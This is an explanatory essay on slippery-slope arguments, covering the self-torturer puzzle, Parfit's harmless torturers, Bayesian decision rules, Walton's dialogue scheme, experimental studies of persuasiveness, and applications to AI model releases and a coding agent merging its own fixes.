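Bratman's defence is itself a slippery-slope argument, and Tenenbaum and Raffman answer it with something like the automaton objection. The man knows that the last setting is unacceptable, so if he is rational he has good reason to think he will stop before it. If he planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26 instead, he is richer and can't feel the difference, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. Bratman could still be right about many real people, but that depends on their psychology and does not follow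 from their being rational.

White objects instead that plans explain too little. A man who never makes a plan, and drifts to 1,000 while meaning to stop at some point, has broken no plan but has clearly gone wrong. White therefore proposes that the man should choose as if he had planned, advancing only if the step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. At 300 he must compare going on with every earlier place he could have stopped, so 301 being better than 300 doesn't settle whether he should advance.

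This rule also deals with Barry. If someone's only options were settings 799 and 800, taking 800 and the extra money would be sensible. It is a mistake only for someone who could have stopped at 300. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore similarly accepts that each advance may satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he should always advance.

### Judging the pattern

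Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the puzzle by the kind of goal the man has. They call a goal a vague project if success takes many actions but no particular one is necessary. Writing a book is an example. An author who reads one more newspaper article before going back to work will still finish the book, and so will one who reads two. An author who always reads one more article will not finish, although no single article made the difference.

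On their view, a vague project requires the author to write often enough, and permits writing on a given afternoon even when reading would be more pleasant and do no harm. The self-torturer has two such projects, to make good money and to live a life fairly free of pain, and he is rational if he ends up with an acceptable amount of each. If he goes all the way to setting 1,000, his course of action as a whole is irrational, although no single advance was.

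White objects that the permission is too loose. Suppose you are writing an article at your office when a nearby nuclear plant starts to leak. Staying is likely to shorten your life considerably, and you could easily finish the article at home. It would be absurd to stay and type, even though typing is the sort of thing the project requires. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the permission has exceptions, but White thinks they don't say enough about when it applies. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether vague projects exist. It argues that the wish to avoid pain is a matter of degree, with no vague point at which one has succeeded.

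White's rule is more useful to someone who has to decide this week. Tenenbaum and Raffman can tell the man that he must stop somewhere, but under their theory he makes no mistake by going on today.

None of these writers advises the man to refuse the first advance. He should advance at least a few times, because the early money matters far more to him than the early pain. Elson makes the same point about staying up late. If you never traded a minute of sleep for a minute awake, for fear of staying up all night, you would never get out of bed. The self-torturer case is therefore not enough for a slippery-slope argument against A. It shows that reasonable people can arrive at B, but unless they have grounds to think they will be unable to stop, the remedy is to set a limit rather than refuse A.

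### The harmless torturers

The self-torturer hurts only himself, and he alone can stop. In a 1984 case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. In one version, each torturer turns up a single victim's current a thousand times, until the victim is in agony. In the other, each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's current once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each can claim to have harmed nobody.

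If tiny harms add up, the claim that no torturer does any harm is false. Each torturer now inflicts a thousandth of an agony on each of a thousand people, which comes to the same total as when each tortured one person. Parfit thought it a mistake in "moral mathematics" to suppose that imperceptible effects on others cannot make an act wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how large a harm is, is a better way to deal with tiny effects on large numbers of people.

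The remedies for the self-torturer do not work well when there are many torturers. If one of them makes a plan to stop and keeps to it, that removes only a thousandth of the pain. Each of the others can point out that stopping alone would make no noticeable difference, so the torturers need an agreement, or somebody who can stop them all.

### A series of AI releases

A developer might release a new model every few months and approve each one because it is better than no release. "Better than no release" can mean better than keeping the previous model or better than never having released any model, and a harmful series of releases can pass either test.

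A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative harm. Suppose that each release raises online fraud by 1 per cent, and that the developer's tests cannot detect a rise of less than 5 per cent. Every release would pass, but after fifty of them fraud would be about 64 per cent higher. The developer could detect the trend by also comparing each model with the one ten releases earlier, which would show a rise of about 10 per cent. This remedy resembles Carlson's list of widely spaced settings.

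Comparing each release with a world without models fails in another way. If we read the settings in Elson's example as releases, releases 11 to 15 each leave the world better off than no releases would have, but worse off than if the developer had stopped at 10. Under White's rule, the developer would have to compare each release with every earlier point where it could have stopped.

Some of the danger may come from a small chance of disaster with each release, as with the smoker's cigarettes. Dougherty (2013) discusses a similar case in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. Many people think it wrong to cure any number of headaches rather than save one life, but acceptable to cure a headache with a treatment that carries a tiny risk of death. Dougherty argues that these views are inconsistent, because if we take the tiny risk often enough, someone will probably die. If each release carried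 an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, seventy releases would make a disaster about as likely as not. To judge whether the benefits justified that risk, the developer would have to consider the expected loss over all the releases, not just one.

Like the self-torturer's choices, AI releases often come in small steps with real benefits. They are also hard to reverse once customers have built products on the model, and impossible to reverse if the weights are open. This matters because the self-torturer would have no problem if he could turn the dial back and keep his money.

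The self-torturer's dial rises in even steps, but the risks of AI may jump. If one model is the first that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a developer that judges releases one at a time could refuse to release it, provided its tests reveal the ability beforehand. The self-torturer also never gets a warning, since no week feels worse than the one before, whereas a developer might get one when criminals use its model in a serious fraud. A warning helps less if the weights are already public, or if the harm is slow, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

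With several developers, the case is closer to Parfit's. A developer that stops removes only its own share of the harm, and its customers may go to a competitor.

A developer can plan ahead, as Quinn recommends, but it knows less than the man in Quinn's example. He can try setting 300 before he decides where to stop, whereas a developer cannot try a model it has not built. White's rule applies only when a person could foresee enough to make a plan and nothing relevant has since changed unexpectedly. Quinn also allows the man to revise a reasonable plan if he learns something new. Every new model provides new information, so a developer that wanted to continue could nearly always find a reason to revise its plan. To be of much use, the plan would have to state in advance what findings would justify going further and who would judge whether the developer had them.

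## How probable and how bad the endpoint must be

The self-torturer is better off advancing a few settings and then stopping. Someone who wants to refuse A altogether must claim that the danger of reaching B outweighs the benefits of A. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely B is and how bad it would be.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have built this idea into a Bayesian theory of argument. Such a theory treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which people should revise by Bayes' theorem when they get new evidence. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford 2006), they argue that textbook examples of fallacies are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form may be good. In their view, the claim that banning automatic weapons would be the first step towards a communist state is a weak argument against a ban,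 because that outcome is so unlikely. They find "Legalising cocaine will lead to more heroin use" stronger than the same claim about cannabis. And if legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and listening to reggae, only the increase in heroin use would be much of a reason against it.

A slippery-slope argument recommends a decision, whereas most textbook fallacies are arguments about what is true, so Corner and colleagues analyze it using decision theory. Under this theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Two people who apply this rule correctly can still disagree about A if they assign different probabilities or care about B to different degrees.

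### The decision rule

Let b be the benefit of A and L the loss from B, measured on the same scale. If we take A, we gain b and face B with whatever probability it then has, so A is worth b − P(B given A) × L. If we refuse A, we gain nothing but may still face B, so refusing is worth −P(B given not A) × L. Refusing is therefore better when

[P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × L > b

The left-hand side is the expected loss due to A. Corner and colleagues describe the probability of a slope argument as the chance of B given A, but a decision also depends on the chance of B without A. If B is 90 per cent likely with or without A, the danger of B is no reason to refuse A.

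The rule assumes that B would be equally bad whether or not A led to it, and that b includes all of A's other effects, such as other harms A prevents.

### A developer opens its model to the public

Suppose an AI developer lets a few selected customers use its model over the internet and is considering opening it to the public (A). A critic fears that criminals will end up running a very powerful model on their own machines to commit fraud, and that nobody will be able to cut them off (B). The critic expects five links between A and B. Many businesses will build products on the model, then press for a version they can run themselves. The developer will publish the weights of a small model to satisfy them, and later the weights of its most powerful one. Finally, criminals will strip out the safeguards.

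The critic gives each of the five links a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier links have happened, so the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Suppose also that B has a probability of 0.10 if the developer refuses A, that B would be a loss of 100 units, and that A is worth 10 units. For now, assume that once the developer has taken A, B can happen only through this chain.

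A then raises the probability of B by about 0.23, so the expected loss is about 23. That is more than twice the benefit, so the developer should refuse, even though B would probably not happen. With these probabilities, the argument succeeds if B would cause a loss of more than about 44 units.

Now suppose that the developer's board must approve any publication of its most powerful model, and would block 60 per cent of the publications that would otherwise go ahead. The probability of B after A falls to 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.13. That is only 0.03 more than without A, so the expected loss falls to about 3 and the argument fails. It would fail at any blocking rate above about 39 per cent. Someone raising the automaton objection therefore needs to claim only that people are likely enough to stop before B, not that they certainly will.

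The board is easy to overrate. The 60 per cent has to describe how the board will behave once thousands of customers rely on the model, which may be quite different from how it would vote today. If the critic already allowed for the board when choosing 0.8 for the fourth link, the developer is counting the same safeguard twice. The board would also need to use its veto in about a quarter of cases, so if each veto cost 30 units in lost contracts, vetoes would add about 7 to the expected loss of 3, making A slightly worse than refusing.

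The argument can also fail because of rival developers. Suppose there is no board, but rivals are so likely to publish equally powerful models that B has a probability of 0.30 even if this developer refuses. A then raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.33, so the expected loss it adds is again about 3. The critic could be right about all five links without giving this developer enough reason to refuse.

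### Chains that look too strong

People who find each link plausible tend to find the whole chain plausible, and forget that the probabilities multiply. Each link in the critic's chain has a probability of 0.8, but the whole chain has a probability of only about a third. With ten links at 0.8, the probability would be about 0.11, almost the same as the probability of B without A, and the expected loss would be less than 1.

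### Chains that look too weak

The opposite mistake is to list enough steps to make any outcome look nearly impossible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most a 2 per cent chance of the nomination.

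By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets, in which people bet on events, gave him a 75 per cent chance. Two more stages at 50 per cent each would have given him only 25 per cent. According to the page, a low estimate may have been reasonable in August, but Silver's mistake was more likely in the later stages, because if Trump had already won four times, Silver's doubts about his support were probably wrong and Trump's chances at the fifth stage were much better than even.

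The links in a slippery slope often have a common cause, so multiplying their average probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose the critic thinks the developer is equally likely to be firm or to give in easily. Each link has a probability of 0.95 if the developer gives in easily and 0.35 if it is firm, for an average of 0.65. Someone who multiplied that average across five links would get 0.12 and dismiss the argument. But a developer that gives in easily completes the chain with probability 0.77, and a firm one almost never does, so the overall probability is about 0.39. After four links have happened, the developer is almost certainly the kind that gives in, and the fifth link has a probability of about 0.94.

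Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. If a sceptic splits the critic's five links into ten smaller ones and still gives each 0.8, the probability of the chain falls from 0.33 to 0.11, even though the process is the same. The sceptic should have raised each link to about 0.89.

His remaining complaint is that people often forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. The calculation about the developer made this mistake by assuming that the chain was the only way to B after A. Rivals won't stop publishing their models just because this developer has opened its own to the public. If they still have a 0.30 chance of bringing about B, regardless of what this developer does, the probability of B after A is 0.53, not 0.33. A then adds 0.23, and the argument succeeds after all. The same correction in the case with the board, where B had a probability of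 0.10 without A, raises the expected loss from 3 to about 12, slightly more than A is worth.

"Rivals will do it anyway" is a good reply only if the circumstances that would lead this developer to B would mostly lead its rivals there too. If the same demand would make both this developer and a rival publish their weights, criminals will get a powerful model in much the same circumstances whether or not this developer starts down the slope. If the companies decide for unrelated reasons, each one that starts down the slope adds to the danger.

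Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages. Another of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman disagrees. Writing as jefftk in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he points out that his probabilities were conditional, each assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. He also saw no significant alternative route to revival. Businesses often estimate the share of potential customers who will buy by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the total.

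Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine the world after several surprising events, and that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to a 75 per cent chance. His defence of the method seems right, because the product is arithmetically correct if the probabilities are conditional and the list includes every route. But it also helps to estimate the probability of the whole chain directly, perhaps from the record of similar warnings, and if the two figures are far apart, to find out why.

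A critic can also exaggerate the probability of B by listing many routes to it. Ten independent routes, each with only a 5 per cent chance, together make B about 40 per cent likely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse.

### Do people weigh slope arguments this way?

In 2006, Corner and colleagues published an experiment testing whether slippery-slope arguments are more convincing when the endpoint, B, is more probable and when it is worse. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each read four scenarios and rated the argument in each from 0 (unconvincing) to 10 (very convincing). The topics were voluntary euthanasia, identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and an end to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. The researchers wrote four versions of each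 scenario, in which B was either likely or unlikely and either very bad or moderately bad. Each student read one version of each scenario and saw each of the four combinations once.

In the euthanasia scenario, the very bad endpoint was an increase in "medical murder", and the milder one was that other patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. In the version meant to make medical murder seem likely, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be difficult to write. In the unlikely version, the association promised strict guidelines and said that doctors who broke them would lose their registration.

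The students rated an argument about one point higher when B was likely, and slightly more than one point higher when B was very bad. Both differences were statistically significant. Adam Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), reports that probability accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in ratings and badness for 11 per cent, after he removed differences in how generously students rated arguments in general.

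The decision rule multiplies probability by loss, so it also predicts that the badness of B should matter more when B is likely. The ratings leaned this way, but the interaction between probability and badness was not significant. The researchers suspected that they had too few participants, and they say they found the interaction in later work. Judging by this experiment alone, the students may have been adding the effects of probability and badness instead of multiplying them.

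A more basic limitation of the experiment is that its scenarios varied only two of the rule's four quantities. They didn't vary the benefit of A or how likely B was without A, so the students' ratings don't show whether people notice when B is likely anyway. The euthanasia scenario also varied whether a medical association supported or contradicted the warning, so students may have trusted the association without thinking about how the slope would work.

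Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, again found that probability had a robust effect, and traced part of it to how easily people put A and B in the same category. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, cite a 2016 study by Haigh and others in which who made the argument also affected how convincing people found it.

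### Disputes about how bad B is

Another experiment in Corner's thesis suggests that people don't always keep the loss from B separate from the benefit of A, as the rule requires. Participants rated a bad outcome as slightly less bad when avoiding it would require a big sacrifice from them. Corner suggests that people who are unwilling to make the sacrifice feel less uncomfortable if they tell themselves the outcome wouldn't be so terrible. The effect was small, about a third of a point, and the arguments were ordinary warnings about consequences, not slippery-slope arguments. But refusing A is also a sacrifice, so someone who very much wants A may count its benefit twice, once directly and again by playing down how bad B would be.

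The philosopher Thomas Douglas, whose argument Jefferson describes in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, gives a better reason to doubt that B is as bad as it looks. If the slope works by changing people's values, we should expect future people to find B acceptable, and their opinion is some evidence that it is. This evidence is stronger the more likely the slide is. The changes of opinion that led from the abolition of slavery to the acceptance of interracial marriage, for example, were improvements.

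Suppose the example also includes a 20 per cent chance that B would turn out to be harmless. The expected loss from A falls from 23 to 18, which is still more than the benefit of 10. The chance would have to be above 56 per cent to defeat the argument against A, and future people's approval alone would rarely justify that much confidence. As Jefferson points out, Douglas's argument does not apply when the fear is that people who already have different values will get their way. It also doesn't answer the developer's critic, who doesn't expect anyone to come to approve of fraud.

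### When the endpoint is a catastrophe

Corner and colleagues note that it can be rational to avoid an action with only a small chance of leading to a particular outcome, if that outcome is catastrophic enough. This matters for AI because the outcome may be loss of control over AI systems.

Suppose that B is a loss of a million units and A is still worth 10. A critic then needs to show only that A raises the probability of B by more than 1 in 100,000. If B could not happen without A, a chain of fifty steps, each with a probability of 0.8, would be enough. A critic could easily imagine fifty steps from an AI agent that adds calendar entries to the loss of human control, and it would be hard to prove that every step has a probability below 0.8. This argument would rule out nearly everything, so it must be flawed.

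Small risks add up over many decisions, such as a series of releases. A developer that ignored each risk, as people often do with very small probabilities, could therefore make a disaster likely.

The better reply is that if taking A could change the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, so could refusing it. Opening the model to the public might start the slide towards unrestricted copies, but it might also let independent researchers find a dangerous flaw while the developer can still correct it. If the first effect adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of catastrophe and the second subtracts 2 in 100,000, the same million units are, on balance, a reason to take A. Nobody can estimate such numbers well enough to know which is larger. If we call the catastrophe infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite whether we take A or refuse it, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

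A critic who has evidence for a particular route to catastrophe has a much stronger argument. If there were good reason to think that A raised the probability of B by 1 in 100, and no comparable reason to think that refusing A was dangerous, the argument would not depend on tiny probabilities.

### Slippery-slope arguments as precautionary arguments

When nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the links, one response is to treat the argument as an appeal to precaution instead of a forecast. Andow, in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, does this for the argument that even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, should be opposed because it will lead to deployment. Critics have called this argument weak because it seems to depend on dubious premises. Andow replies that it should be read as relying on a precautionary principle, and that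 the worry then deserves to be taken seriously. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, defends what he calls the "precautionary slippery slope argument" for science and policy more generally.

How much the precautionary principle helps depends on the version. The best-known version is in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, which Stefansson discusses in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That is enough to answer someone who says we should ignore a slope until we are certain it exists. It does not require us to refuse A, because refusing might not be cost-effective.

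A principle of refusing any step that might lead to catastrophe would be much more useful to the opponent of A, but it would also forbid refusing, since that might lead to catastrophe too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists paralysis among the standard criticisms of such principles. The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued that some precautionary decision rules conflict with attractive principles of rational choice. His critics reply that he assumes more knowledge of probabilities and values than people have when they need precaution, but *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his results to cases where people lack that knowledge.

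The decision rule allows a more modest kind of precaution. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the critic's five links each have a probability of 0.5 or that they each have a probability of 0.9. The expected loss from opening the model is about 3 in the first case and about 53 in the second, allowing for the 0.10 chance that B happens by other routes whether or not the developer opens the model. The average is 28, so if the developer has to decide today, it should keep the model closed and forgo the benefit of 10.

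But perhaps the developer could wait a year and watch what happens to a competitor that has just opened a similar model. If waiting loses the developer 1 unit and shows whether the links are weak or strong, it can go ahead when they are weak, for a net gain of about 7 units, and refuse when they are strong. Waiting is then worth between 2 and 3 units on average, which is better than either refusing permanently or going ahead now.

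## Who has to prove what in a slippery-slope dispute

A developer deciding for itself can apply the decision rule to its own probabilities and act on the result. In a public dispute, the two sides seldom agree on the probabilities, and neither can prove what will happen several steps ahead. The outcome may depend on which side has to provide evidence.

Walton (1992) built his account of slippery-slope arguments around the question of who has to prove what, using more than fifty case studies. He treats the argument as a move in a dialogue between an agent considering A and a critic who advises against it. In a summary quoted in van der Burg's review of the book, Walton calls these arguments "defeasible", meaning that they hold only until someone gives a good enough answer. They also often succeed in shifting the burden of proof, which is the duty to support a position or give it up. A critic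 can therefore succeed without proving that A will lead to B, as long as he gives the agent something she has to answer.

### The parts of the argument

In 1992 Walton distinguished four types of slope, which work through causes, precedents, vague concepts, or a mixture of these. Other scholars complained that he had not said what the four have in common, and the legal scholar Eric Lode argued in 1999 that slippery-slope arguments have no single form. In his 2015 paper, Walton responds with a scheme that he thinks fits them all. In this report's letters, it runs:

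1. The agent is considering A.
2. A would lead to a further action, which would lead to another, and so on to B.
3. Somewhere in the sequence is a grey zone, with no exact beginning or end.
4. The agent can stop until she reaches some point in the grey zone, but nobody can say in advance which point.
5. After that point, she cannot stop and will be carried on to B.
6. B is a catastrophe.
7. So the agent should not do A.

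Walton says it is difficult or even impossible to find an example in the literature that meets all the requirements for a reasonable slippery-slope argument, so he makes one up. A student offers Alice free heroin at a party, and her father, Bob, tells her never to take it, even once. At first she could stop whenever she liked. But people differ in how quickly they become addicted, and she can't know when she will become unable to stop.

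Bob also says that the pleasure of the drug would make Alice likely to take it again, and that withdrawal symptoms would later make it very hard to give up. Walton calls factors that lead from one step to the next "drivers" and treats them as optional premises that support the others.

Drivers can also be legal or logical. In 1989 the United States Supreme Court held that burning the American flag in protest was protected speech. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this could also forbid burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He wrote that judges would have to consult their own political preferences to decide. Walton counts this as a slope driven partly by precedent and partly by the vagueness of terms like "free speech". The case fits Walton's scheme only loosely, because a court that feels bound by consistency has not lost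 control the way an addict has.

The scheme also has trouble with the automaton objection. Walton imagines an agent who thanks the critic for the warning and says she will stop before the grey zone. He replies that the critic is not claiming she might lose control at the first step, though the critic could add that argument. But if the grey zone starts at the fifth step, the six premises give her a reason to stop well before the fifth step and no reason to refuse A. To reach Walton's conclusion, the critic must add that the zone may begin almost at once, or that the agent will keep going while she still believes she can stop, both of which are plausible for heroin.

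Scholars haven't agreed on this scheme or any other. Stancu (2026) notes in *Where do slippery slopes live in conversation in reasoning or in between* that many have proposed forms for the argument, and that these often differ.

### When the other side owes an answer

In February 2015, British MPs voted to allow creating babies with genetic material from three people to prevent diseases caused by faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Opponents called it the first step on the road to "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others.

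Walton thinks this reply is good enough for now. The opponents had named only A and B, so they still had to describe the steps between them and explain why parliament couldn't refuse a later one. If they did, the supporters would have to give a fuller answer. *The Economist*'s "automatically" is too strict a test, since the opponents only need to show that A makes designer babies sufficiently more likely, but they had given no reason to believe that either.

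Walton says one of the most important questions to ask a critic is whether someone could draw a bright line through the grey zone. He lets supporters of the first step reply that a line could be drawn before they know where it would be, because courts often sharpen vague terms as cases come up. This seems too generous to them, since he expects the critic to describe the whole slide. The promise of a line is worth something if a court or regulator already draws such lines, but much less if nobody has that job.

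Walton's premises, the question about a bright line and the decision rule together suggest a short checklist for any slippery-slope argument:

1. What exactly are A and B?
2. What are the steps between them?
3. What would push people from each step to the next?
4. When would it become too hard to stop, and would anyone notice in time?
5. Could someone draw a line before then, and would it hold?
6. How bad is B, and how likely is it if people refuse A?

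Suppose an engineer tells her manager, "If we let the coding agent merge its own bug fixes, soon nobody here will understand our software." Merging a fix makes it part of the firm's main code. The proposed change is fairly clear, because at present an engineer reviews every fix. The prediction could mean only that no engineer will know every part of the program, which is already true of most large programs. The alarming reading is that no engineer will be able to repair a serious failure without the agent's help.

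The sentence leaves the next three questions unanswered, so the manager can fairly ask, "How would that happen?" The engineer might say that the agent will go from bug fixes to small features and then to redesigns, because it writes code faster than people can read it and every review delays a release. The engineer might add that reviewers will move to other projects, new staff will never learn how the program works, and each unread change will make the next one harder to review. The firm won't know it has lost the ability to take over until something breaks that the agent can't fix.

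The manager now has to answer her, but he doesn't have to prove that the slide is impossible. He could propose that the agent merge only fixes of under fifty lines, and none that affect payments. The engineer should ask who could change that rule and what they would do when it delayed an important release. The manager could instead use the last question on the checklist. If the reviewers already approve most changes without reading them, the firm is losing its understanding of the software anyway, and refusing A would preserve little except their formal approval.

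### A slope argument against slope arguments

The philosopher David Enoch (2001) argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that these arguments can be turned against themselves. A typical one admits that there is a real difference between A and B but says that people will be bad at abiding by it. To use such arguments well, we have to tell which distinctions people are good at abiding by, which is also difficult, and we sometimes get it wrong. Enoch reasons that if we start using good slippery-slope arguments, we are bound to end up using bad ones, so we should use none.

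Two of the psychologists behind the Cardiff experiment described in the previous section replied in 2007 that Enoch's argument fails on conceptual and empirical grounds. The students' ratings in that experiment rose with the probability and badness of B. This supports the empirical objection because it suggests that people can to some extent tell strong arguments from weak ones.

It also does not follow that mistakes will multiply just because people sometimes fail to tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients, but that is no reason to stop diagnosing. Enoch would need to show that using good slippery-slope arguments makes people accept more bad ones, and that this does more harm than ignoring every good warning. If his argument succeeds, it is itself a good slippery-slope argument, although he might accept this and say it should be the last one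 we use.

His worry is more convincing as a warning about particular settings, such as a parliamentary debate, where someone who hears a dozen slippery-slope arguments has little time to ask six questions about each.

### Who finds these arguments convincing

Haigh, Wood and Stewart, in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change* (2016), studied what listeners infer from slippery-slope arguments. They wrote 24 arguments, for example that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to involuntary euthanasia being legal too, and asked 23 people what each showed about the speaker's attitude to the first step. In 76.8 per cent of cases, they answered that the speaker opposed it. In a second study, 45 students rated how undesirable each endpoint was and how strongly the argument implied that people should reject the first step. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.85).

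On average, the same students gave the endpoint, B, a probability of 0.18, or 0.25 if A happened. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the arguments raised the perceived probability of B. But the students gave both figures after reading the argument, so the difference may only reflect what they already believed about A and B. To measure the effect of the argument, the researchers would have needed a group who never saw it.

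They also tested whether it matters who is speaking. In an eye-tracking study, readers took about 2.2 seconds to get past the second half of an argument when they had just learned that the speaker supported A, and about 1.9 seconds when the speaker opposed it. Another 45 students rated the arguments as less persuasive when they came from a supporter of A, but on average they did not find the arguments persuasive from either speaker, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Enoch's worry.

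A speaker's opinion of A has no effect on whether A leads to B. If anything, a warning from someone who wants A deserves more trust, because they have a motive to keep quiet about the danger. The students may have found it odd for a supporter to argue that way without explanation.

How logical a slippery-slope argument seems also varies with the listener's politics. Anderson et al. (2025) ran 15 studies with participants from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. In most of them, people rated how logical they found a set of everyday arguments, for example that someone who breaks a diet with one cookie will want ten tomorrow and soon regain 15 pounds. On average, participants who were one standard deviation more conservative rated the arguments about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Political extremity made no consistent difference. Anderson, Ruisch and Kouchaki (2026),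 in *Slippery slope thinking links religiosity to punishment*, found a similar pattern for religious belief in eight samples from the United States, India and Turkey.

To see whether the political difference appears in ordinary writing, Anderson et al. collected 57,456 comments from four political communities on Reddit. They asked ChatGPT to rate how much each comment relied on slippery-slope thinking, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a lot). Comments averaged 0.47 in the two right-leaning communities and 0.40 in the two left-leaning ones, a small difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

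The measure was also rough. The researchers rated 391 of the comments and agreed exactly with ChatGPT on 67.5 per cent, which is only modestly better than chance. They collected all the comments in February 2024, when a Democrat was president, and people may warn of slippery slopes more often when the other party is in power.

None of this shows that conservatives are more often wrong about slopes. The survey arguments were mostly weak ones from textbooks and philosophy websites, so low ratings were usually right. But a person who dismisses every slippery-slope argument would also do very well on such a test, despite rejecting good arguments like Bob's advice about heroin. A fairer test would also include strong arguments, preferably about slopes whose outcome we now know.

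When Anderson et al. told participants to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before answering, the average rating of slippery-slope arguments fell from 4.49 to 4.00 on a nine-point scale. Ratings fell more among conservatives than liberals, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people saw either a three-step argument or the same argument without its middle step. They found it more logical with the middle step, and conservatives rated it higher than liberals did only when that step was included.

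By Walton's standards, that preference is reasonable, because the middle step begins to explain how A would lead to B. But it is misleading about probability, because adding a step to a prediction cannot make it more likely. Dan is no more likely to spend an extra $5 today, an extra $20 tomorrow and then go broke than he is to spend the $5 and then go broke by any route.

### A case where the two accounts disagree

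Corner and colleagues discuss the claim that if Britain accepts voluntary identity cards, it will end up with compulsory ones. They think this is extremely likely, perhaps because the cards would work well as a security measure. Suppose a voter agrees and puts the probability of compulsory cards at 0.7 with the voluntary scheme and 0.1 without it. If compulsory cards would be a loss of 20 units and the voluntary scheme is worth 5, the scheme adds an expected loss of 12, which is more than it is worth, so the voter should oppose it. On the Bayesian account, the one-sentence claim is therefore a strong argument.

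Walton is not sure that the objection to voluntary cards is an argument. The speaker names no steps and no grey zone, and on the surface the objection is only a prediction. Walton is reluctant to add a point about security, because the speaker never made it and might not accept it. He thinks supporters of the cards do not yet have to answer the objection.

The accounts conflict because the voter supplied most of the evidence herself. The sentence reminded her of something she already believed about governments. Someone without that belief would learn from it only that the speaker opposes the cards, and could reasonably ask for more evidence.

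A slippery-slope argument can also meet Walton's requirements when the outcome it predicts is unlikely. The engineer's story about the coding agent meets them all, but if it needed five steps, each with a probability of only 0.5, it would come true about 3 per cent of the time. The manager would still have to answer her, but could be right to go ahead.

Walton's account is more useful for running a debate between people who start with different beliefs, and the Bayesian account is more useful for deciding what to do afterwards. They conflict again when the debate ends without enough evidence on either side. If the critic has the burden of proof, A goes ahead by default. That is sensible when the firm can easily undo A. When it can't, and B would be very bad, wrongly accepting A may do far more harm than wrongly refusing it, so there is a good case for making the person who proposes A produce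 the evidence.

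## How one policy decision makes the next more likely

Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* largely catalogues answers to the automaton objection, which is that people who accept policy A can simply stop before policy B. Volokh starts from a simplified world in which slopes are unlikely. Voters there are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and rank the options in a tidy order, so if B is unpopular today, it will still be unpopular after A has passed. Many of his mechanisms depend on ways real voters, legislators and judges differ from these idealized voters.

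Suppose a city has no street cameras (position 0). It could install cameras and wipe the tapes every day (A), or add face recognition and keep the tapes forever (B). Suppose also that 30 per cent of people like 0 best, 40 per cent like A best and 30 per cent like B best. If everyone who likes 0 best prefers A to B, and everyone who likes B best prefers A to 0, then A's supporters can join B's supporters to get A, and then join 0's supporters to stop there. As long as opinions and group sizes stay the same, A's supporters risk ending up with B only if enough of the others like A least.

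### Votes that change when nobody's opinion does

Cost can produce that ranking. In Volokh's version of the camera example, 20 per cent of voters oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want A but not B, and 60 per cent like B. But three in ten of those who want cameras of either kind think they are too expensive, so a proposal for B would fail with 42 per cent, while one for A passes with 56 per cent. A few years later the cameras are up and face recognition costs little extra. All 60 per cent then vote for B, so those who wanted only A have helped to bring about the result they like least by voting for A.

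A first step can also make the next one easier in ways unrelated to money. Officials who have run a small scheme for a few years know how to avoid its early mistakes, so voters trust them with a larger one. The first step may also give officials a legal power they lacked. American police are not allowed to search every house for guns, but if guns were banned, an existing gun register would show police where to look and might persuade a judge to allow searches of those homes.

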